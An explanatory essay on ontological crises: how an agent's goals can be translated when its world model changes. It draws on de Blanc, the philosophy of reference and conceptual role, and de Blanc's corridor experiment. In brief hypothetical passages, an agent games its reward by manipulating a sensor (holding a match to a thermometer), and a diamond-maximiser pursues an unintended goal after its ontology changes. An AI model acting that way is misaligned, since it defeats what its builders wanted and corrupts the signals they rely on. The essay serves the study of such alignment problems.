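# When a World Model Changes: Preserving a Goal's Conceptual Role or Its Referent

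## Goals, world models and the two components of a goal's content

An agent is a person, animal or machine that acts to achieve something. To have a goal, it needs a picture of the world that includes the thing it aims at, and that picture can turn out to be wrong. The standard human example on LessWrong, an online forum that has hosted much discussion of the problem, is a believer who loses faith in God. Goals that made sense in the old view of life become obsolete or even meaningless in the new one, and the person has to rebuild a set of preferences. It is then hard to say whether any of the rebuilt goals are the old goals in new words or different goals.

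Theorists of artificial agents have mostly treated this as an engineering problem. Philosophers of language and mind approached it by asking what makes a thought about one thing rather than another. They came to distinguish a concept's role in someone's thinking from the thing in the world that the concept refers to. Most of what follows depends on that distinction, but explaining it requires some technical background first.

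### World models, ontologies and utility functions

A world model is the representation an agent uses to predict what will happen and what its actions will bring about. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel et al., 2025) defines it more precisely as any approximation, with bounded error, of P(s′ | s, a), the probability that taking action a moves the environment from state s to state s′.

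The same paper proves that an agent cannot be good at a wide range of multi-step goals without having learned such a model. In the proof, an observer gives the agent either-or goals, where achieving one of two sub-goals is enough, and watches which one it pursues. A competent agent tends to pursue the likelier one, so its choices reveal the probabilities. If the agent can handle goals of up to n sub-goals, with a failure rate of at most δ relative to the best possible agent, then the observer can recover each probability P to within √(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))). The recovered model is more accurate when the agent can handle longer goals and fails less often. The choices of agents that look only one step ahead reveal nothing useful about these probabilities. The proof assumes a finite environment that the agent observes fully and whose laws stay the same. It also takes as given the set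 S, which an agent may have to give up.

An ontology is the kinds of objects, properties and states that a world model includes. An agent can change its predictions substantially without changing its ontology. For example, a cook who learns that water boils at a lower temperature on a mountain has only corrected a number. But if the cook learns that water consists of molecules, which break away from one another when it boils, the cook's ontology gains a new kind of object.

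The last piece is the utility function U from S to the real numbers, which assigns a number to each state or outcome, higher for those the agent prefers. To judge an action a in state s, the agent multiplies P(s′ | s, a) by U(s′) for every possible s′ and adds up the results. Suppose a room is either warm, with utility 1, or cold, with utility 0. If switching on the heater makes warmth 90% likely and doing nothing leaves it 20% likely, the two actions score 0.9 and 0.2, so the agent switches on the heater.

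Both factors in that sum depend on the same s′. If the agent replaces S with a different set of states, it can learn a new P from experience, but it has no comparable way to get a new U. The old U assigns values only to states in the old set.

### The ontological crisis

Peter de Blanc, then at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a research group concerned with advanced AI, called this predicament an ontological crisis in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011). By his definition, an agent faces the crisis when it upgrades or replaces its ontology and its original goal "may not be well-defined with respect to its new ontology". He used "model" and "ontology" almost interchangeably, which causes no problems in his examples because the two change together.

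His main example is an agent that models the world using classical physics and has the goal of keeping a region of space at a particular temperature. In classical physics, temperature depends on how atoms move, so a programmer can write the goal as a function of their motion. The agent then adopts a quantum ontology, in which atoms are neither clearly defined nor fundamental and may not appear at all. Its utility function still depends on the motion of atoms, but the agent can no longer find those inputs in its world model.

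The example is milder than it looks, because physicists kept the concept of temperature through the quantum revolution. *Natural Latents* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2025) uses the temperature of a gas at equilibrium as its standard example of a quantity that carries over between models that make the same predictions. The region still has a temperature. The agent has lost the way its goal referred to that temperature, but with a little ingenuity it could presumably find another.

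LessWrong's *ontology identification* describes a more troubling case, an imaginary agent that wants as much diamond as possible. Its programmers know about atoms but not nuclei. They define diamond as carbon atoms bound to four other carbon atoms, and they let the agent consider only hypotheses in which atoms are basic. The agent then receives evidence for nuclear and quantum physics. A person who wanted diamonds would conclude that a carbon atom is really a nucleus with six protons, together with its electrons, and would keep making diamonds. The agent can't consider that hypothesis. The simplest one left to it is that an enormous computer, built of classical atoms, is simulating quantum physics and sending the results to the agent's camera. So it tries to make diamonds in the universe that contains the computer. De Blanc wrote that an agent must resolve its crisis before it can make plans,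 but the diamond case suggests that an agent can do something worse, which is to keep planning in pursuit of something nobody wanted.

One way to avoid this problem is to define the utility function on the agent's sensor readings, since the list of possible readings stays the same whatever the agent comes to believe about their causes. De Blanc notes that AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by the computer scientist Marcus Hutter, works like this, since it always tries to maximise the values arriving on a reward channel, and that humans and other animals rely partly on something similar. He rejects this approach because an agent's builders care about changes in its environment, and a reading is only a proxy that the agent may learn to manipulate. For example, an agent whose goal was a high thermometer reading could hold a match to the bulb instead of warming the room. A goal about the room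 itself has to refer to the room in the terms of some ontology, which exposes the goal to an ontological crisis. De Blanc instead proposes translating the utility function by matching the structure of the old model to that of the new, a method he describes as ad hoc.

### Conceptual role and referent

Any translation has to preserve something about the old goal, and the two candidates are its conceptual role and its referent. For a person who wants a gold wedding ring, the conceptual role of "gold" is its place in their thinking: the evidence that triggers the concept, the inferences it supports and the actions it prompts. A buyer who notices a yellow shine, an unexpected weight and a hallmark thinks "gold", and infers that the ring will be expensive and will not tarnish. Wanting gold also leads the buyer to a jeweller instead of a hardware shop. The referent is the thing, kind or quantity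 in the world that the concept picks out, here the metal whose atoms have 79 protons.

People rarely need to tell the two components apart, because the rings that prompt their "gold" thoughts are usually gold. But a well-made fake prompts the same thoughts. Hilary Putnam observed in *Meaning and Reference* (1973) that most people care whether a gold wedding ring is really gold, not just whether it looks like gold. Few of them could test it themselves. In Putnam's account, they rely on a division of labour in which some people wear gold, others sell it and others know how to check it. He admitted that his concept of an elm was exactly the same as his concept of a beech, yet his word "elm" still referred to elms. Philosophers have offered causal theories to explain how this is possible.

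The more exact definition of conceptual role comes from *Advertisement for a Semantics for Psychology* (1986), by the philosopher of mind Ned Block. He defines it as a representation's causal role in reasoning, deliberation, and whatever else links sensory input to behavior, excluding its other causes and effects. Block compares this to the culinary role of herring, which includes everything about herring that affects human dining or is affected by it, but not the fact that herring may occasionally amuse penguins.

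Someone might still hope that a complete description of the role would settle the referent, so that keeping the first would automatically keep the second. Putnam invented Twin Earth to show that it would not. Twin Earth is a planet exactly like ours except that the liquid in its lakes and taps, which people there call "water", has a long chemical formula abbreviated as XYZ. At ordinary temperatures and pressures nobody can distinguish XYZ from H2O. In 1750, before anyone on either planet knew the relevant chemistry, an Earthling called Oscar and his counterpart on Twin Earth could have been exact duplicates in their thoughts and feelings, with the same beliefs about what each called "water". Yet Oscar's word referred to H2O and his counterpart's to XYZ, just as they would in 1950. Each man used the word for whatever is the same liquid as the local samples, and it may take a great deal of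 science to find out which liquids are the same. The role is identical in the two men, and the liquid is different. (Human bodies are largely water, so the two could not strictly be duplicates; Putnam's version with aluminium and molybdenum pans avoids the difficulty.)

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Narrow Mental Content*, some philosophers, including Gabriel Segal, deny that such cases show that the content of a thought depends on the thinker's surroundings. Segal points out that concepts such as witch and ghost have no referent, yet people still reason with them and act on them. This suggests that the inner part of a concept's content explains behaviour even when the concept has a referent. At the other extreme, Tyler Burge and Robert Stalnaker hold that nearly all content depends on the surroundings, and they doubt that purely inner content is of much use.

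### The two-factor theory, for beliefs and for goals

According to the two-factor theory, a compromise between these camps, the content of a mental state has two components, an internal conceptual role and an external reference. One early source is a 1977 paper by Hartry Field, who defined conceptual role through probability. On his definition, two sentences have the same conceptual role for a thinker if the thinker gives them the same probability given any other sentence. In Colin McGinn's 1982 version, one component explains behaviour and the other fixes the conditions under which a belief is true. McGinn insisted that the two "must be mutually independent". Toribio (1997) quotes and criticises this version in *Twin Pleas*. Block defended the theory in 1986 as a foundation for psychology. He limited conceptual roles to what happens inside the thinker's body and left open which theory of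 reference should supply the other component.

The reverse of the Twin Earth case is also possible. *Semantics, Conceptual Role* (Block 1997) gives the example of the thoughts "Superman flies" and "Clark Kent flies", which are about the same man and differ only in role. A reporter may badly want to interview Superman and have no wish to interview Clark Kent.

That last example concerns a wish, and the theory applies to desires and intentions as well as beliefs. Block's own cases include them. In one, his trousers are on fire. He is standing in front of a swimming pool, thinks that water puts out fires, and jumps in. His duplicate on Twin Earth jumps too, into a pool of XYZ. The role they share is part of the explanation of why they both jump. In another case, a tour bus carries people from both planets. The Earthlings prefer drinking water to drinking petrol. The Twin Earthlings have no thoughts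 about water, so they lack that preference and have a matching one about XYZ instead. Block took this to show that psychology needs the inner component, because nothing in the passengers' genes or in the stimulation of their senses accounts for the difference between the two groups.

A desire for water has a role in planning. It makes a thirsty person look for a tap, fill a bottle before a long walk and turn down petrol. It also has a referent, the substance the desire is about. The role explains what the person does, and the referent determines whether they got what they wanted, at least if the desire was for water and not for anything that would quench thirst.

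Two objections to the theory matter for goals in particular. The first is that if every inference counts towards a concept's role, almost any change of belief alters the role. A new world model changes many beliefs at once, so no role could survive it exactly. Block responded by replacing "same" or "different" with degrees of similarity, which means a goal's role can be preserved only approximately. Toribio raises the second objection, against McGinn's claim that role and reference are independent. Toribio argues that people generally succeed when they act on their beliefs, and that McGinn's claim leaves this unexplained. That seems right, but Toribio grants that content is a hybrid of the two, and a connection that usually holds can still fail when someone discovers that the world is not as they thought.

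The goal of De Blanc's temperature agent has both components. The role of its concept of temperature consists of how the agent calculates temperature from the motion of atoms, what readings it expects and when it turns up the heat. The referent is how hot the region actually is. *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents* (2016), a thesis from the University of Tartu, describes the task as connecting ontologies to goals so that a change in the ontology does not change the goal's effect. "Effect" could mean the agent's behaviour, which depends on the role, or the condition that must hold for the agent to succeed, which depends on the referent. There is no need to choose between role and referent unless a change of world model can preserve only one of them. In that case, the question is which one must be preserved for the goal to count as the same.

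## What it means for role and referent to conflict

### Two translations of one goal

Suppose an agent cares how much of some thing C a state contains. In its old ontology, it could measure the amount of C in any state s and score the state as U(s) = u(amount of C in s), where u turns amounts into utilities. After the ontology changes, the agent still has u, but it has to find something in the new states to apply u to.

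A role-preserving translation applies u to the amount of the role-filler, which is whatever in the new ontology satisfies the conceptual role of C exactly or nearly. A referent-preserving translation applies u to the amount of whatever C referred to all along, however differently the new model describes it. The two translations conflict when there are two available actions a and b such that a has the higher expected utility on one translation and b has the higher expected utility on the other. They can assign different utilities without conflicting. For example, if one translation always gives twice the score of the other plus ten, the agent will act the same way on either.

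For example, suppose a prospector wants as much gold as possible, and recognises gold by its colour, its weight and the fact that it doesn't tarnish. Chemists then discover that two metals have all of these properties. One is the element with 79 protons, which is what people have been calling "gold" all along, and the other is a look-alike from a remote northern valley. Digging in the north gives a 90% chance of a kilogram of the look-alike, and digging in the south gives a 50% chance of a kilogram of gold. If utility is the number of kilograms, then under the role-preserving translation the expected utility is 0.9 in the north and 0.5 in the south, because either metal fills the role. Under the referent-preserving translation it is 0 in the north and 0.5 in the south. The translations conflict because the first favours digging in the north and the second favours digging in the south. If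 the northern valley were empty, both would favour the south.

Whether there is a conflict therefore depends on the agent's options as well as its concepts. Oscar, who lived on Earth in 1750, could want water all his life without facing a conflict, because he had no way to get XYZ. Block describes a traveller from Earth who lands in a body of XYZ on Twin Earth and radios home that there is water all around. On Putnam's view, the message is false. If the traveller had come to collect water, a full tank of XYZ would count as success on the role-preserving translation and failure on the referent-preserving one. An agent's two translations could agree for years and then conflict because the agent gained a new ability, such as space travel.

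### Five outcomes

A change of world model can affect the two components of a goal in at least five ways.

| What survives | Example of a goal | What the agent can translate |
|---|---|---|
| Role and referent | Keeping a room at a set temperature, after quantum physics | Both, usually with the same result |
| Role only; the referent vanishes | Finding a sister who never existed | The role |
| Role; the referent splits | Repairing "the gene" for a trait, after molecular biology | The role, and any of several referents |
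| Referent only; the role collapses | Caring for cats, if cats turned out to be robots | The referent |
| Neither | Isolating a chemical "principle", after phlogiston theory | Nothing, at least directly |

The prospector's goal belongs with the room's temperature at the top of the table, since the old tests for gold still work and gold still exists. But the prospector faces a conflict, because role and referent can both survive a change of world model and no longer match.

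The missing sister comes from *Ontology Identification Problem In Computational Agents*, which uses her to illustrate a goal that turns out to be unfounded. A system with this goal may know exactly how to recognise a sister and what to do on finding her, but the goal has no referent for a translation to preserve. The system has to accept a substitute or give up, which may be a hard choice but isn't a conflict between two translations.

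A goal about phlogiston loses both its role and its referent. Eighteenth-century chemists thought phlogiston was a substance that burning things gave off, and they classed it as a "principle". Block notes that no term or combination of terms in modern physics has a role much like that of "principle" in their theory. He credits Kuhn with observing that modern scientists have to learn part of the old language before they can understand the theory at all.

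### Whether any role survives a revision

Three of these five outcomes require a role to survive a change of world model. One objection to all three is that almost any change of belief alters a role. The objection rests on holism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Meaning Holism* defines as the claim that a change in the meaning of any one term changes the meanings of all the rest. *Theory-Dependent Terms* (Papineau 1996) sets out a familiar argument for holism. According to this argument, some terms get their meaning from the theory they belong to, and nobody can divide the theory's assumptions into those that define the term and those that merely say something about it, so all of the assumptions contribute equally to the term's meaning.

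The philosophers Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore regard this as a reason to reject the idea that meaning is conceptual role. Their paper *Why Meaning (Probably) Isn't Conceptual Role* calls the argument a slippery slope. It leads to the conclusion that no two people ever share a belief, nobody can contradict anybody else, and nobody can change their mind, because the belief they give up is never the one they used to hold. The consequences for goals would be just as strange, since an agent would acquire a new goal whenever it learned anything. The believer who loses faith would be in the same position as the cook who corrects a boiling point, and an ontological crisis would be no different from ordinary learning.

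Some philosophers and historians of science accepted much of this. Norton (2010), in *Dense and Sparse Meaning Spaces*, collects the passages in which Thomas Kuhn and Paul Feyerabend argued that successive scientific theories are incommensurable, partly because their shared words differ in meaning. For example, Kuhn discussed the people who called Copernicus mad for saying that the earth moves. Kuhn thought a fixed position was part of what they meant by "earth", so Copernicus had to change the meaning of the word before his claim could make sense. Kuhn also thought that referents could change, and gave the example of "mass", which he thought referred to different things in Newton's physics and Einstein's. He accepted that people who held such different theories could learn to translate for each other.

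Feyerabend's example was temperature, which is also what De Blanc's agent cares about. In classical thermodynamics, heat never flows by itself from a cold body to a hot one. In kinetic theory, which explains heat by the motion of molecules, it can, though this is extraordinarily unlikely on any visible scale. Feyerabend concluded that the two theories have incommensurable concepts of temperature. Even if he was right, an agent that heats a room would have no reason to act differently after switching from one theory to the other. This is a good reason to define conflict by how the translations rank the agent's options, since a change of meaning that never alters a ranking is harmless to the goal.

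The best-known answer to Kuhn and Feyerabend centers on reference. Norton traces one version to Israel Scheffler, who argued in 1967 that a term's sense can vary from theory to theory while its referent stays the same. On this view, Copernicus and his critics really disagreed about the same planet, and the critics were wrong. A goal concerning that planet, such as sailing around it, could carry over intact from one side's theory to the other's.

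This answer works only if the referent stays the same, and Norton argues that this depends on how crowded the space of possible referents is. He compares it to weighing a bag of coins of about 5 grams each. If the coins weigh 51 grams in total, there must be ten of them, because there can't be 10.2. Similarly, Jews, Christians and Muslims hold incompatible beliefs about Jerusalem but all refer to the same city, because no other city nearby fits their descriptions nearly as well. A pilgrim who changed religion on the way would still be heading for the same city. Mathematical functions are much more crowded, so almost any change to the description of one picks out another. For example, y = x and y = sin x are different functions even though they are nearly equal close to zero. An agent whose goal is to maximise an exactly specified function therefore can't rely on the referent to stay the same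 when it revises the specification.

Norton's argument applies under both main theories of reference, whether a word's referent depends on descriptions or on causal history. But it covers only the referent, so someone who wants to keep a goal's role still has to answer the holist's argument.

### What selects the core of a role

One answer is Block's appeal to degrees of similarity, which he models on the degrees of belief in decision theory. He also says that similarity of meaning has many dimensions, which creates a difficulty for goals. Suppose the prospector's gold runs out, leaving only the look-alike, which has the right colour but is worthless, and platinum, which has the wrong colour but sells for a high price. Each preserves a different part of the role. A prospector who wanted to make ornaments would prefer the look-alike, and one saving for old age would prefer platinum. Which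 candidate is the most similar role-filler therefore depends on how much weight each dimension gets, and the old concept of gold may not contain those weights.

The other answer is that only a core of the role has to survive. The traditional candidate is the set of analytic inferences, which are valid because of meaning alone. W. V. O. Quine's attack on the distinction between analytic and other truths led many philosophers to doubt that any inferences are analytic. Block also objects that if the core of "cat" leaves out inferences such as "can probably purr" and keeps only the supposedly analytic ones, such as "is an animal", then "cat" and "dog" have the same core.

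Fodor and Lepore argue that advocates of conceptual roles need analytic inferences anyway. The meaning of a phrase depends on the meanings of its parts, but its full role often doesn't. For example, a person may think that brown cows are dangerous without thinking that brown things or cows in general are. The inference to "dangerous" then belongs to the role of "brown cow" but doesn't come from the role of either word. Only analytic inferences, such as the one from "brown cow" to "animal", are sure to carry over from the parts to the whole. Block replies that a word's role can include what it does in combination with other words. If so, an agent can't translate its goals one word at a time. If a farmer wants to keep brown cows away from the children because he thinks they are dangerous, translating "brown" and "cow" separately would lose the connection to danger.

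A more practical suggestion is to use psychology to find the core. According to *Atomism, pluralism, and conceptual content* (2020), the models that best explain how people sort and reason about things treat each concept as a limited bundle of information, and that bundle is the core. In some models it describes a typical member of the category, and in others it describes causal relations, such as hunger making cats scratch. This gives the holist a reasonable answer, but the paper also argues that people have several kinds of concepts, and that a bundle's contents may depend on the task. A jeweller may use different features to recognise gold than to decide whether to invest in it. A translation that kept one bundle could lose the other, and psychology wouldn't help us tell which belonged to the goal. *Holism, Concept Individuation, and Conceptual Change* goes further, arguing that a concept's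 boundaries depend on the interests of whoever is studying it.

Papineau argues that there is usually no need to find the exact core. On his account, a theoretical term refers to the one thing that satisfies its defining assumptions, if anything does. Some of the assumptions people make about that thing definitely help define the term, some definitely don't, and for the rest there is no fact of the matter. The assumptions that definitely help define "atom" might be that atoms are the smallest parts of matter that chemists can separate, that each element has its own kind, and that they combine in simple whole-number ratios. Whether having a nucleus is also part of the definition may be unsettled. But only one sort of thing satisfies the definite assumptions, and it has a nucleus, so the word refers to the same things whether or not the definition includes nuclei.

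Papineau also denies that people must change what a word means when they abandon the theory behind it. A chemist who stops believing in phlogiston can still use the word in its old sense to say that there is no phlogiston. The chemist will no longer blame phlogiston when a flame goes out in a closed jar, but that is a change of belief about the world. Conceptual role in Block's sense includes what the chemist would infer about the flame, so part of the word's role has changed, even though on Papineau's account its definition can stay the same.

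To discover which assumptions are definite, Papineau suggests asking people what they would say if an assumption, for example one about atoms, turned out to be false. If they are sure they would say that there are no atoms, the assumption helps to define "atom". If they would say that there are atoms but that they had been wrong about them, it doesn't. If they aren't sure, its status is probably unsettled. We can adapt this test to goals by asking what the agent would pursue if an assumption failed. What the agent would pursue could differ from what it would say. For example, someone might say that a metal with the wrong number of protons wasn't gold and still be happy to wear it.

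Imprecision stops being harmless when a discovery shows that something can satisfy the definite assumptions without satisfying the unsettled ones. People once took it for granted that the shortest path between two points in space also obeyed Euclid's geometry. Relativity showed that it may not. We could then say either that physical space has no straight lines or that its straight lines aren't Euclidean, and Papineau thinks the old meaning of "straight" doesn't settle which. The opposite problem arises when the definite assumptions fit too many things, as when molecular biologists found that several kinds of stretches of DNA meet the undisputed criteria for being a gene.

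Papineau doubts that any principle governs how scientists resolve such cases. Scientists once wrongly thought that "electricity" and "caloric" both named fluids, yet they kept the first word and dropped the second. He suggests that scientists who want to appear to be continuing a tradition keep its words, while those who want to break with it say its objects don't exist. This doesn't worry him, because the choice is only about how to use words. Scientists on either side can describe the same facts in full without the disputed term.

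An agent with a goal has to choose between role and referent when they conflict. Suppose a navigator has instructions to fly in a straight line and learns that the shortest path isn't Euclidean. The navigator can state all the facts about the available paths without using the word "straight", and still not know whether to follow the shortest one or report that the instructions are impossible, because those facts don't include how much anyone wants each path. If the navigator simply copied the physicists' vocabulary, the ship's course could depend on whether some physicist had wanted to seem revolutionary.

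### Whether any role can go with any referent

So far we have assumed that a role and a referent belong together before the world model changes. Fodor and Lepore's *Holism* (1992) asks what connects the two on a two-factor theory. In an example of theirs that Block reports, they ask why, if the two factors are separate, a sentence couldn't work just like "Water is greenish" in people's reasoning while its truth depended only on whether 3 is prime.

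A goal of this kind would be absurd. An agent might look for taps, fill bottles and refuse petrol because of a desire that is satisfied if 3 is prime. That desire would be satisfied before the agent did anything, and would remain so even if the agent died of thirst. A referent-preserving translation would keep this condition even though it had no connection with anything the agent did. If roles and referents were often paired this way, there would be little reason to care about preserving referents.

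Block answers that the two-factor theory doesn't have to say which roles can go with which referents, and that anyone who believes in both faces the same question, which is fair but leaves the question open. His 1986 argument is more helpful. He claimed that a concept's role determines how its reference works, though not what the referent is. He uses Saul Kripke's story that Moses might have been an Egyptian fig merchant who spread tales about himself. People who accept the story say that Moses didn't do what the Bible says he did, not that he never existed. In Block's view, this reaction reflects the role of the name, which people use for whoever stands at the start of the right causal chain, whether or not he fits the description. The world then determines who that was. Nobody could use "water" in the ordinary way and refer to the fact that 3 is prime, because the ordinary use makes the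 word refer to a substance in the speaker's surroundings.

An agent's concepts therefore partly determine whether its goals can face a conflict between role and referent. On hearing about the look-alike, one prospector might say "So that stuff in the north isn't gold", while another might say "So there are two kinds of gold". The second prospector counts anything that fits the description as gold, so the look-alike is part of the referent and the two translations agree. Only the first prospector can face a conflict, because the role of "gold" in that prospector's thinking includes a rule that ties the word to the familiar samples. This rule excludes the look-alike, which passes the tests of colour and weight.

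I don't think it follows that the first prospector should obey the rule and dig in the south, even if keeping the referent would be a way of keeping the most important part of the role.

A person can accept the rule for what the word "gold" refers to and still want something else. The prospector may agree that the look-alike isn't gold, but realise that all they wanted was a bright metal that doesn't tarnish.

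Toribio objects that Block's link between role and reference is too thin because it determines which theory of reference applies to a word without explaining how a thinker's own abilities connect the thinker to what the word refers to. This gap matters to an agent that has to act. Suppose both metals turn up in the same riverbed and the prospector can't tell them apart. Knowing that "gold" refers to the same metal as the familiar samples doesn't help the prospector decide which nuggets to keep. Until an assay is available, the prospector will collect the same mix of nuggets under either translation, even though the two translations assign it different values.

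## Holding the role fixed: functional definitions and structural translation

When an agent's world model changes, it can keep a goal's role only by working out what fills that role in the new model. Philosophers of science have a similar problem with the vocabulary of theories, and David Lewis's *How to Define Theoretical Terms* (1970) offered a general solution. De Blanc's procedure for translating utility functions applies much the same idea to a class of simple models and is exact enough to show what happens to particular goals.

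### Naming whatever fills the role

Lewis (1972), in *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, illustrates the method with a detective story. A detective tells the guests at a country house that three people, whom he calls X, Y and Z, planned the murder of Mr Body. X was once Body's partner in the gold fields of Uganda, Y set a bomb in the attic, and Z got a lead pipe from X in the billiard room. The guests have never heard these names used this way, so they know only what the detective has said about X, Y and Z. If they then find out that the story is true of Plum, Peacock and Mustard, in that order, and of no other three people, they have to conclude that X is Plum, Y is Peacock and Z is Mustard.

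The general method begins by joining all the claims of a theory into one long sentence, T[t₁, …, tₙ], where t₁ to tₙ are the terms that the theory introduces. Every other word in the sentence is an old term, meaning one that people already understood. Old terms needn't describe observations. They can be mathematical, for example, or words like "because". Replacing each new term with a variable gives the formula T[x₁, …, xₙ], and a list of n things that satisfies the formula is a realisation of the theory. The new terms then name the members of the only realisation:

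(t₁, …, tₙ) = the one list (x₁, …, xₙ) such that T[x₁, …, xₙ]

The right-hand side contains only old terms and variables, so the definition isn't circular, even if the theory explains each new term by its relations to the others, as the detective does when he says that X met Z.

Lewis also gives a medical example. Physiologists suppose that certain cells secrete a hormone of unknown composition, which controls the speed of a certain reaction. Biochemists later discover that exactly one substance fits this description, and they work out its formula. Together with the definition of the hormone, their discovery implies that the hormone is that substance. Lewis stresses that this is a deduction, arguing against the usual view that scientists choose to identify the two because it makes their theories simpler.

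If he is right, some goals are easy to translate. A doctor who wanted to raise a patient's level of the hormone can restate the goal in the new chemical terms without deciding what is worth wanting. The biochemists' evidence for the new substance was also evidence about how it relates to the old hormone. When an agent has a good reason to change its ontology, its evidence for the new ontology must often be evidence about how the new relates to the old.

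### Near misses and rival candidates

Few theories are exactly true, so under a strict version of the method most scientific terms would name nothing. Suppose the detective says that Y went up to the attic at 11:17 when it was really 11:37. His story is true of nobody, but the guests would hardly conclude that X, Y and Z don't exist. Lewis therefore lets the terms name the members of the nearest realisation, provided it is near enough and nearer than any other. He called the idea of a near-realisation "hard to analyze, but easy to understand".

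Some parts of a role may matter more than others to whether a candidate is near enough. In *Naming the Colours*, Lewis (1997) accepts that science may overturn some everyday opinions about colour, but he doubts that anything would deserve the name "red" if people couldn't detect it or if it went away whenever the lights went out. He admits that there is no sharp way to tell which opinions are open to compromise, which is much the same as Papineau's puzzle about which assumptions define a term. Someone who wants a red front door faces the same puzzle. If redness turns out to be a way of reflecting light, the door can still be red. But if the nearest thing to redness were a property that doors lost at dusk, that person might reasonably decide that no door could be what they had wanted.

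The detective's story might also be true of two groups of people, say Green, White and Scarlet as well as Plum, Peacock and Mustard. Lewis at first thought that the names would then name nobody, because a role that two people occupy has no single occupant. In *Reduction of Mind*, he later leaned towards Hartry Field's view that the names are ambiguous between the two groups. The difference would matter to a constable ordered to arrest X, who would have two suspects on Field's view but no one to arrest on Lewis's original view.

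A more detailed theory is less likely to have several realisations, but Lewis points out that it is also more likely to have none. Goals have the same problem. A collector who wants the sword that a certain king carried in battle may learn that the king carried three. If the collector had wanted the one that had a ruby in its hilt and broke during the fighting, there might be no such sword. A designer who describes a goal's object in great detail to protect the goal therefore makes rival candidates less likely, but also makes it more likely that nothing will fit.

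Theories also change more than once, and Lewis considered two views of what happens to their terms. On the first view, a term's definition always comes from the current version of the theory. The meanings of scientific words would then change constantly without anyone noticing, and two physicists who disagree slightly about the value of a constant would mean different things by the same words. On the second view, a term keeps the definition it had when scientists introduced it, and names whatever comes closest to fitting that definition. A historian of physics would then know more than a working physicist about what "electron" means. Lewis found both views defensible despite their drawbacks and didn't choose between them.

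The choice affects where an agent's goal ends up after many revisions. If the agent translates its latest translation each time, small changes can add up to a large one, even though each step goes to the nearest role-filler. An agent that stores its original goal and translates it afresh each time avoids this build-up, but after enough revisions, nothing in the current model may be near enough to the original description.

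### De Blanc's map between models

In one of Lewis's examples, an early theory describes a machine's states only through laws about how the machine's current state and input determine its next state and output. A later theory describes the moving parts and currents inside the machine. If only one set of mechanical states obeys the early theory's laws, those are the states the early theory was about.

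De Blanc's procedure applies to what he calls finite-state models, which resemble the early theory of the machine. Such a model has a finite number of hidden states, which the agent doesn't observe directly. At each time step the agent performs an action, the model moves to a new hidden state, and the agent receives a sensor reading. The probability of each new state depends on the action and the previous state, and the probability of each reading depends only on the current state.

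A model with n states therefore consists of tables of probabilities. Each action x has an n × n matrix Tˣ, in which each column lists the probabilities of moving from one starting state to each possible next state. Another matrix, A, lists the probabilities of the sensor readings in each state. The agent's possible actions and readings depend on its body, so they stay the same when the model changes. Like Lewis's old terms, they have a fixed meaning from which the agent can work out the rest.

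The agent has utilities for the states of its old model, O₀, and needs utilities for the states of its new one, O₁. De Blanc therefore looks for a map φ from the new states to the old ones. The map is stochastic, so it can split a new state among several old states in proportions that add up to 1. The utility of a new state is the average of those old states' utilities, weighted by the proportions. The new utility function is written U∘φ, which means "apply φ, then U".

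De Blanc wants φ to depend only on the structure of the two models, not on how their states are labeled. If the models have the same structure, φ should match their states one to one, and if they have nearly the same structure, φ should nearly do so. He argues that the structures ought to be similar because both models are of the same reality. That seems reasonable for small corrections, but less so when the old model was badly wrong.

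To find φ, de Blanc also looks for a second map in the other direction, which he writes as φ⁻¹ although it may not be a true inverse. The two maps are good if they let each model simulate the other. To predict an action's result in the new model using the old one, the agent translates the starting state with φ, applies the old model's Tˣ, and translates the result back with φ⁻¹. This should give close to the new model's direct prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models should also predict similar sensor readings.

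De Blanc measures closeness with the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how badly one probability distribution approximates another. If P is the true distribution and Q the approximation, the divergence D(P‖Q) is the sum of Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Qᵢ) over all the possible outcomes i. When one outcome is certain and the approximation gives it probability q, the divergence is simply −log q. With natural logarithms, that is 0 if q is 1 and about 0.7 if q is a half, and it grows without limit as q approaches 0. For matrices, de Blanc adds up the divergences of the columns. He then chooses φ and φ⁻¹ to make the following total as small as possible:

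Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

(The formula printed in his paper has an extra map in each of the two sensor terms, which makes the sizes of the matrices incompatible. The version above follows his description in words.)

For this one class of models, the total turns Lewis's notion of nearness into a number. A total of zero means the two models match perfectly, and a small total means each model's states come close to playing the roles of the other's states.

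### The corridor

De Blanc tried the procedure on an agent that believes it is in a corridor of four cells. The agent can step left or right, and if it tries to walk past an end, it stays where it is. Its sensor shows whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five cells.

His program started from random maps and kept making small changes that reduced the total, a method called hill-climbing. It got stuck in different places on different attempts, so he ran it ten times and reported the best result. Each column in the table of φ shows how the map divides a new cell among the old ones (the third column sums to slightly less than 1 because of rounding).

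| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The old utilities were 0, 0, 0 and 1. Averaging them in the proportions shown gives 0, 0, 0, 0 and 1 for the new cells, so the agent still goes to the right end. De Blanc considers this the most plausible answer, and that seems right.

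The split in the middle column follows from the way he measures closeness. Suppose φ assigned the new middle cell entirely to old cell 2. One step left from old cell 2 leads to the left end of the old corridor, which φ⁻¹ maps to the left end of the new one. But one step left from the new middle cell leads to new cell 2. The translated prediction would give almost no probability to the actual result, so the divergence would be very large. Assigning the middle cell entirely to old cell 3 causes the same problem for steps to the right.

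Even with the split, the translation is poor in the middle. An agent that steps right from the middle cell always arrives in new cell 4, but the prediction made through the old model gives that result a probability of only 0.36 and gives the right end about 0.50. De Blanc remarks that an agent can translate its position into the other model and back with little loss of information, which is true at the ends of the corridor but not in the middle. The middle cell comes back as itself with a probability of only 0.276, and is more likely to come back as the cell on its left (0.360) or its right (0.355).

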